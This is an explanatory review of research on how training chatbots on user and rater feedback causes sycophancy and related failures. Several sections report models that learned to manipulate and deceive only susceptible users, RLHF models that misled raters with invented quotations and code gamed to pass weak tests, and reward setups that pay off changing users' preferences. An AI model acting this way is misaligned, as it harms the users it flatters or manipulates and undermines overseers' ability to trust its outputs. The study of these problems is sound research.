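OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an "early assessment". It published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed. The case is much better evidence that formal checks can miss sycophancy, since the model passed all of them and the only warning came from people who had talked with it.

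### Flattering only the people who reward it

Training can reward a chatbot for flattery even if it flatters only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on approval from simulated users. A language model played these users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. Some users were susceptible, meaning they would approve of manipulative or harmful replies.

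The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive for approval, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. They learned to recognise those users from the conversation and treated the others appropriately.

The formula for the best policy helps explain why 2% is enough. It sets the probability of each reply separately for each conversation, based on the scores in that conversation, and doesn't include the share of susceptible users. A model can learn to respond differently to susceptible users and everyone else, as long as it can distinguish the two groups and is trained on enough examples of the smaller one.

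Targeting is also hard to detect. If a model misbehaves only with the susceptible 2% of users, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing none with those users. An average sycophancy score would barely change.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies: mixing in ordinary safety training, and using another language model to filter out problematic replies before the policy trained on them. Each helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Training still rewards any manipulation that the filter fails to detect.

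These experiments show that a model can learn to target people, but not that deployed chatbots do. The researchers decided which simulated users were susceptible and what those users would reward. Real people are less consistent, and their messages may not reveal how they will react. Li and colleagues found that feedback from real people is less usable than feedback from simulated users.

### How flattery affects the people who get it

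*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined advice about personal matters, where there is often no fact to check. The researchers gave 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta several thousand messages about things people had done or were thinking of doing. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed the action.

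One set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included deception and forgery.

The paper's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart seems to show the models about 48 points higher, at roughly 87%. A 48% relative increase would give only 58%.

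The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse the person's actions or to disapprove of them.

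After the live chat, people who had talked with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Reading a single reply had larger effects. In the two experiments, participants felt 62% and 43% more in the right, and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

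Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. No participant compared the two kinds of reply, as a rater does with a preference pair, so these figures are differences between groups. But a product usually shows one reply at a time and collects a reaction to it, so these responses are close to the feedback that developers get. If thumbs-up ratings and return visits follow the same pattern, both training and A/B tests will favour the sycophantic version, which leaves people less inclined to apologise.

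When the researchers kept the content the same but made the chatbot's wording more neutral, people's judgements of the conflict shifted just as much. Lee told reporters that "it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions", according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. The results therefore show the difference between approval and disapproval, but not how much of it came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt. Also, nobody knew who had been at fault in the live chats, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct. The first two experiments don't have this problem, because participants imagined being someone the community had already judged to be wrong.

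### Personal advice from Claude

The *Science* study used test messages that were written for it or taken from Reddit. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked at ordinary use. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used software to find roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life.

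An automatic grader found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships had the most cases overall because many more people asked about them. Typically, Claude heard one side and agreed that an absent partner or friend was in the wrong, or it helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

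Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% of those where they didn't. People pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure. The objections may not fully explain the difference, since people may also push back more on questions where any adviser would find it hard to be frank.

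The 9% isn't comparable with the 51% in the *Science* study, because Anthropic measured only its own models on whatever people happened to ask, while Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers were widely thought to be in the wrong. Anthropic also used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader, although staff checked a small number of its judgements by hand.

Anthropic then used the results in training. It identified the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to build synthetic conversations about relationships. For each conversation, Claude wrote two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the written principles that Anthropic trains it to follow. This uses the developer's standard in place of the user's approval, which had rewarded agreement in GPT-4o.

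Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave each new model the first part of a conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies itself. This is a hard test because a model tends to continue in the same way. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on subjects that the new training data didn't cover.

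Halving the rate is a substantial improvement, but Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new data contributed, because many other things changed between the two models. To find out, it would need a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the synthetic conversations.

Other 2026 results also suggest that chatbots flatter users more when those users resist disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues created 3,298 messages that invite a chatbot to agree with a doubtful claim. On average, the 14 models they tested agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. When the models had no profile of the user, the rate ranged from 0.2% for the best model to 47.9% for the worst, so sycophancy isn't an unavoidable result of modern training.

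### What reduces flattery

The simplest remedy is to add training examples in which the user's opinion makes no difference to the right answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* describes training Google's Flan-PaLM models on such examples, built from public language tasks. A short extra stage of training reduced sycophancy in several tests, and the larger models stopped agreeing with users' wrong sums. However, questions with one right answer are the easiest case, and for most quarrels nobody can specify a right answer to train on.

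Developers can also change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored the replies. The reward model then chose less sycophantic replies than usual, with no retraining. In a test with a model told to flatter, the ordinary reward model, without the added request, picked a sycophantic reply for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, even with 4,096 replies to choose from. A perfect judge would have done so for about 25%, because none of the replies for those misconceptions was truthful.

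Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the earlier example, with β at 0.1, subtracting 0.77 points from the score of every agreeing reply would bring agreement down from 99.95% to the reference model's 50%, so the chatbot would still endorse a false claim half the time. The method also requires knowing which claims are false, which is hardest to establish in the personal conversations where flattery does the most damage.

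Rewriting the grading rubric had a small effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. Rubrics that discouraged values like supportiveness led to 36.9% inappropriate agreement, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric. Leaving out the user's profile had a larger effect, about 7 points on average across the 14 models. But Jin and colleagues' model did better in comparisons when its instructions included a description of the user. A developer could withhold the profile only when the user asks for a judgement. The chatbot would then have access to someone's dietary needs when suggesting dinner, but not to their opinion of their boss when they ask who was right in an argument.

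Any of these remedies can make a chatbot disagree too much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count needless disagreement separately from inappropriate agreement. A chatbot that disputed everything would get a perfect score on inappropriate agreement, but it would also dispute correct statements, such as that hot water shrinks wool.

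## Errors that raters miss and bad data that users supply

A wrong answer can win approval through flattery, but also because nobody in the conversation notices the mistake. Errors enter the training loop when a rater approves a wrong answer that looks right, a user gives false or hostile feedback, or the model trains on its own output before anyone has corrected it.

### Wrong answers that persuade raters

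In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with checkable answers to test whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed all the tests supplied with the problem (34 on average).

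The researchers then asked people to judge the answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

Accuracy barely changed, but approval rose.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
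|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and it argued for one answer throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes started out defending A and ended up defending B. The trained coding model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student thought to write.

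A later critique makes the result much less general. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut the passages to about 482 tokens. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model, which received none of the passage, couldn't reward it for doing so. This meant the policy could improve mainly by becoming more persuasive.

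Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original model had stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. When the researchers tested the new model with shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference.

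The replicators repeated only one of the three experiments, without the human judging. The new model was right more often, but nobody measured whether its remaining mistakes had become more convincing. The replicators also found that the code for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to check.

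According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend the missing information as part of a realistic setup, since raters often can't check everything. That is true of many raters, but a developer would normally let the model read the passage it is asked about. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that RLHF can teach persuasion when the model lacks the information it needs to answer correctly, but only weak support for the claim that this usually happens.

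*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that a model's replies won higher approval but used more misleading language after RLHF. More than 80% of the replies then received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the replies contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

### Why extra ratings can't remove a shared mistake

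Suppose a chatbot recommends a hot wash for a wool jumper, and each rater has a 30% chance of missing the mistake through carelessness. Now suppose the reply also includes an invented quotation from a wool manufacturer's care guide, and 70% of raters believe the quotation. In both cases, the raters judge independently and the developer accepts the majority verdict.

| Number of raters | Chance of accepting the plain reply | Chance of accepting the reply with the quotation |
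|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |

Adding raters brings their combined judgment closer to what most raters believe, which helps only if most of them are right. Similarly, a reward model can average out random errors but learns any mistake that most raters share.

Wen and colleagues' figures suggest that real raters share many of their errors. The students' ratings of programs correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the programs worked. If their mistakes had been independent, two students' ratings would have correlated at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). Between 71% and 90% of the individual judges, depending on the experiment, also got worse at judging after RLHF, so replacing a few gullible people wouldn't have solved the problem.

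Giving raters more time is the simplest remedy. The correct answers in the reading task came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. Wen and colleagues consider untimed expert judgement too expensive for large-scale training, but a developer could save it for test sets and for answers that depend on a source. The experiment didn't compare experts with novices, so it doesn't show how much expertise would help.

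AI can also help raters by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program, breaking a task into smaller parts or arguing the opposite case. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such help hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with. An assistant trained on the same raters' preferences might also miss the errors they miss.

They tested a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them under certain conditions, but it did about as well as guessing on the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

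Automatic checks look more promising where a task allows them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of approval, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. But an automatic check covers only what it tests. The main programming experiment also used an automatic reward, which a program earned by passing the two easiest tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier version's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

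### BlenderBot 3 and hostile users

Paid raters usually try to follow their instructions, but a public chatbot also attracts people who want to make it misbehave. Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States as a research demo on 5 August 2022. Three days later, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that BlenderBot 3 had shown signs of antisemitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president.

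BlenderBot 3 probably hadn't learned these remarks through retraining on conversations with hostile users. Meta's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), as updated that week, describes training on the demo's conversations as a future step. The remarks more likely came from the original model, its web searches or the conversations in progress.

Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 of the demo's conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). They classed 60,128 of these as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Crowdworkers then judged a sample of messages from both groups, with three people per message.

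| Crowdworkers' verdict | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human messages judged good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Human messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot replies judged good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot replies judged inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The chatbot was inappropriate four times as often in adversarial conversations, but still far less often than the people it was talking with. Training a chatbot to imitate people's messages had worked in Facebook's fantasy game, but it made a small version of BlenderBot worse, lowering the share of replies that the reward model classified as good from 83.3% to 79.0%. The share of hostile users depends on the setting. A small advertising test before the launch drew much less hostility than the public demo did after the press coverage.

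Users' feedback was more reliable than their messages, but it still contained many errors. Crowdworkers judged 89.7% of the replies users liked to be good, compared with 82.5% of those with no feedback. They also judged 45.8% of the replies users flagged as inappropriate, and 53.2% of those flagged as nonsensical, to be good. If the crowdworkers were right, training directly on those complaints would have penalised a good reply about half the time.

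Users also left most inappropriate replies unflagged. They flagged about 0.1% of replies as inappropriate, while crowdworkers put the share at 1.1%. Meta's announcement gave the users' figure, which probably understated the true rate about tenfold.

### Deciding which users to trust

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents ways to filter out bad feedback by looking at everything a user has submitted, since repeated strange labels are more likely to be deliberate than a single one. In the basic method, the researchers train a classifier on part of the feedback and use it to predict the labels in the rest. They repeat this until every label has a prediction, then remove all feedback from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.

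A less drastic version gives each label a trust score:

trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to this label, g is the average probability it gives to the user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose two users both call a borderline insult safe, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.45. With α at 0.5, the label scores 0.68 for a user whose other labels average 0.9, and 0.33 for a user whose other labels average 0.2. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the first user's label and discard the second's.

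Ju and colleagues tested the methods by training a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages. When every user was honest, it misclassified 4% of test messages. They then made half the users trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, and the error rate rose to 31%. Removing individual suspicious labels reduced it to 19%, and removing suspicious users as well reduced it to 12%. If they had known exactly which labels to remove, the error rate would have been 8%.

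The filters failed against users who wrote only subtly abusive messages and labelled all of them safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and rose to between 28% and 38% with the three methods that considered users' histories. The classifier had never been trained on such messages with correct labels, so it could not identify the users who mislabelled them.

This kind of trust score measures agreement with other users, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them make. If nearly everyone liked the advice to hot-wash wool, a textile expert who kept marking it down would look like a troll. User filtering therefore works best when hostile users are a minority and make different mistakes from everyone else.

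Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released in 2016, is a well-known case of hostile use. Ju and colleagues cite a commentary on it when they discuss people who deliberately try to teach a chatbot bad behaviour. We can learn something about users' intentions from this case, but little about retraining on feedback, because it doesn't establish how Tay produced its replies.

User filtering helped only slightly when Xu and colleagues applied it to BlenderBot's real feedback. A reward model trained on users' thumbs ratings matched crowdworkers' judgements 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on crowdworkers' judgements matched 88.8% of the time, with only about a quarter as many judgements as there were thumbs ratings. Crowdworkers also supplied the test's answers, which gave that model an advantage, but a modest amount of paid checking still seems to have helped more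 than the filter.

To build the improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, the researchers used their reward model and a safety classifier to label the chatbot's replies good or bad. They discarded replies labeled good if the user had written unsafe messages elsewhere in the conversation. Training then made good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies good, and the figure rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% over three iterations. In an experiment with the smaller model, training directly on users' thumbs ratings had brought no significant gain.

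That is a substantial improvement, but the researchers considered all the test conversations safe, so 94.4% doesn't show how the chatbot handled hostile users. In the most adversarial conversations, the same kind of training had lowered the small model's safety score from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers raised it to 99.6% by teaching the model to change the subject in unsafe conversations and not to change it in safe ones. Their own safety classifier produced these scores, so people might have found more problems.

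### When a model trains on its own work

The later iterations of BlenderBot 3x learned partly from the model's own replies, which the reward model had sorted. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when the sorting is less reliable and the training continues for much longer.

In Kongsilp's experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to the results. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night, Kongsilp used SFT to train a small add-on to the model on the accepted attempts. Kongsilp varied the judge and tested the model on 50 shopping tasks it had not trained on. The untrained model scored about 13 out of 100.

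| What decided which attempts to train on | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | – | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 55 | 27 |
| The model's judgement after reading the user's words | 45 | 23 |
| No training | – | 14 |

In a separate experiment, Kongsilp let five models judge their own work for a year with the user's words available. The models improved quickly and then lost most of the gain. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended at 5. The one model that trained on true outcomes for a year finished at 61. Redesigning the add-on to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline.

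The models trained on true outcomes mainly learned to complete a purchase. They bought something in 99% of test tasks, compared with 19% for the untrained model, but their purchases did not match the requests any better. The models that collapsed had almost stopped buying anything.

Kongsilp then used a separate model, fixed throughout the experiment, to judge attempts from the user's reaction. With more realistic users, three of five shopping models collapsed after the first night. Each had trained on one to three failed attempts that the judge had wrongly scored as successes. In one attempt, the user got no shoes and left with "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the judge gave it the top score.

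A stricter judge, which first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result, mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. With this judge, four of five shopping models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the scores from training on true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though failures made up only 2 to 10% of their training examples.

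The cause of that slower decline is unknown, but the model may have had too few training examples. The strict judge accepted about two a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was used to select them. Kongsilp suggests testing this explanation by training on true outcomes while limiting the model to two examples a day.

The first night gives the clearest evidence that training on bad examples harms models, because all the models start from about the same level. Of the 20 shopping models whose examples came from a separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never trained on anything. Across 97 two-week runs, a higher share of failed examples was also correlated with a lower final score (−0.81), though this may partly be because a model that has already collapsed produces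 mostly failures to train on.

### When the user can't see the mistake

In Kongsilp's shop, the simulated users always knew whether the purchase was right. A second test simulated customer service, and the customers could see the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had done the job. They sincerely thanked the agent after failures, and in 80% of the conversations that the strict judge accepted, the agent had not done the job.

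A simple calculation shows how this can compound. If a model reproduces the mixture of successes and failures it trains on, each round changes the odds of failure as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of failures accepted / share of successes accepted)

In airline tasks, before any training, the judge accepted 30% of failed conversations and 6% of successful ones, which would make the odds of failure five times as high among accepted conversations as among all conversations. Kongsilp notes that refusal is the right answer in some airline tasks, and a customer who has just been refused is less likely to sound pleased. On airline tasks, the score of the larger model tested (1.7 billion parameters) fell from 25% to 2% over 30 days.

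The formula leaves out a lot, including forgetting. In retail tasks, the judge accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so the formula predicts improvement. But the same model's retail score fell from 11% to 3%. Even training on true outcomes lowered its overall score from 23% to 13%. Most of the successful examples came from airline tasks, so the model got better at those and worse at the others.

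These experiments used very small models, simulated users and only a few runs per condition. The models trained on true outcomes learned only from their first attempts, while the other models in the shop could learn from second attempts too, so the judge wasn't the only difference. A larger model may judge its own work better and decline more slowly. But a customer's thanks still wouldn't help it improve if the customer can't see whether the booking is right.

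### What fresh human data changes

Kongsilp cites earlier research in which models trained on their own output got worse over successive generations. In the simplest case, each model trains on unselected text written by the previous one, so rare material can disappear by chance. If white vinegar appears in 1% of replies about stains and the next version trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none mentions it. A model trained only on those replies would not learn to suggest it.

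This differs from the failures in Kongsilp's shop, which came partly from wrong examples that a judge had accepted. The year-long run that used true outcomes suggests that training on a model's own output needn't destroy a skill if the selection is accurate. It doesn't show that the model's output stays varied, since the shop mostly tested whether the model could finish a purchase.

A chatbot loop that keeps receiving human data can recover what the model has lost. If people write a tenth of the examples in each round, and 1% of theirs mention vinegar, vinegar appears in 0.1% of the next round's examples even after the model has stopped suggesting it. If each version then mentions vinegar as often as its training examples do, the share climbs back towards 1% over later rounds. Restarting from an older model and keeping old comparisons, as Anthropic did, also limits the loss.

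A thumbs-up can't bring back a reply that the chatbot no longer gives, but a rewrite or a detailed correction can if the person knows the right answer. Kongsilp's self-judging models had access to a user's reaction every day for a year and still got worse, so contact with people isn't enough by itself to prevent decline. He suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. These signals arrive late and have their own biases, but they can reveal a mistake that the user hadn't noticed when thanking the chatbot.

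## How raters and users change as they talk with the model

People learn from conversation, so talking with a chatbot may change what they like. If so, the next round's feedback partly measures the chatbot's own influence. The usual accounts of flattery and style habits leave this out, because they treat people's preferences as fixed while the model moves towards them.

Suppose 55% of raters prefer a chatty answer about a stained jumper to a plain one, and training makes the chatbot chattier. After a few weeks of talking with it, 60% of the same raters prefer the chatty answer. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes both kinds equally often, the best policy is chatty 88% of the time for the first set of ratings and 98% for the second. The comparisons don't show whether the raters discovered a real advantage in chatty answers or just got used to them. An A/B test can't show this either,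 because earlier versions helped to form the tastes of users in both groups.

### When the reward depends on the person's state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal definition. Researchers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the situation, and a reward function R. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, and call the result a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process:

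M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of the person's possible states of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule T now gives the chance that an action changes the person's state of mind θ as well as the situation. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same person can score the same reply differently at different times.

In a made-up example, a user starts out preferring plain answers, and scores a plain answer 1 and a chatty one −1. A single chatty answer permanently changes the user's taste, so that later chatty answers score 3 and plain ones 0. The conversation lasts five turns.

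| Taste that sets the scores | Five plain answers | Five chatty answers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's initial taste, R_θ₀ | 5 | −5 |
| The user's taste at each turn, R_θₜ | 5 | 11 |
| The user's taste at the end, R_θ_H | 5 | 15 |

If each answer is scored by the user's taste at that turn, the first chatty answer scores 2 points less than a plain one would have, and every later one scores 2 points more. Chatty answers, which change the user's taste, therefore get a higher total score than plain ones in any conversation of more than two turns. If all answers are scored by the user's final taste, chatty answers score higher even in a one-turn conversation, because the user's taste has already changed when the scoring happens.

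Carroll and colleagues give a similar example in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first step, because Bob doesn't want it, and earns 100 for each later step.

Scoring by people's initial taste seems to remove any reason to manipulate them, but it also holds them to opinions they might have outgrown. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the client would otherwise have come to question. Scoring by people's taste at each moment respects what they are experiencing, but it rewards the model for making them easier to please. Scoring by their final taste has the advantage that people often judge better in hindsight, but it ignores their earlier objections.

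Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious allows the system to influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as happy with the result as with no system at all. Under that objective, the system does nothing in Bob's case.

Standard RLHF has been likened to scoring replies by the user's final taste, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. However, Anthropic and Meta train on one reply at a time, so their models aren't rewarded for an answer that scores worse now but changes the user's taste in a way that raises later scores. This training can still reward persuasion within a single reply, and people can change between training rounds even when nothing rewards the model for changing them. Retraining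 the reward model may not help, because a user who has come to believe conspiracy theories will ask for more of them.

### How an AI's bias spreads to people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people pick up an AI's bias. First, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

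The researchers then trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. Noise in the answers explains the increase. When they trained the classifier on correct labels with a 3% lean towards "sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they used random labels with the same lean, it called every set sad, because a classifier that can't learn anything from the faces makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common answer.

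Fifty new participants then did the task with the classifier. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change their minds. Before working with the classifier, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in an average of 56.3% of their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's answer on that trial, which is a large effect (Cohen's d = 0.84). This rate rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4% in the sixth. In a parallel group that saw other people's answers instead, the rate went from 50.6% to 51.5%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

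Part of the difference came from what people believed about their partner. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI but 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers passed the AI off as a human, participants still became more biased, but less than when they knew it was an AI.

The influence can also improve people's judgment. In another task, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm pushed their estimates to the right, and they underestimated how much it had affected them.

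Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they ran it only once. They never retrained the classifier on data from the people it had influenced, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing. They also didn't test whether the bias lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites an earlier study by Vicente and Matute in which people kept copying a biased AI's mistakes in a simulated medical task after the AI stopped helping them. No one seems to have independently replicated the face experiment yet.

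### People who talk like chatbots

Chatbots also affect the words people use. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched 737,083 hours of podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours. They kept only unscripted conversation, where speakers aren't reading out a chatbot's text. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before its launch.

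Between 13 and 18 months after the launch, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). In sports podcasts, it was slightly less common than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount.

"Delve" later fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. The fall began around the time people started to recognise "delve" as a sign of chatbot writing. Exposure can therefore turn people against a word as well as towards it, as may have happened with "nuanced".

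Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. When they later had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

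Because the researchers assigned the words at random, this is strong evidence that a short conversation can change someone's vocabulary, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about ratings, because someone who says "mug" after hearing it may not prefer a reply that contains it. Still, the final choice between words resembles what a rater does. A model trained to imitate people's own messages, as Facebook's fantasy-game bot was, would learn the borrowed word directly.

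### A month of conversations

Two longer studies examined whether people come to want different things from a chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI and instructed 981 people to talk with an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. People's preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

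In two shorter experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then assigned them to one or the other at random. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. But talking with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally asked for a person.

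Return visits therefore partly measure people's earlier exposure to the model. A version that gets people to discuss their personal lives may bring them back more often even if a later version would have helped them just as well. The *Science* study of flattering advice likewise found that a single chat could make people more willing to return.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people. The researchers varied how strongly the models sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but showed more signs of attachment and a growing intention to seek AI companionship. The researchers found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

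This model would therefore appear to get worse if the developer measured users' enjoyment, but better if the developer measured their wish to return. Engagement measures like Meta's are closer to measuring the wish to return. So even a developer who scores the model by the user's taste at each turn has to decide which of the two to measure.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop could eventually lead to *lock-in* of a whole population's beliefs, in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and stays dominant while the alternatives fade.

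In one mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new, imperfect measurement and tells the AI what they now believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same measurements again and become overconfident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

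Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. For a group with N members, including the AI, the beliefs settle on a false value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

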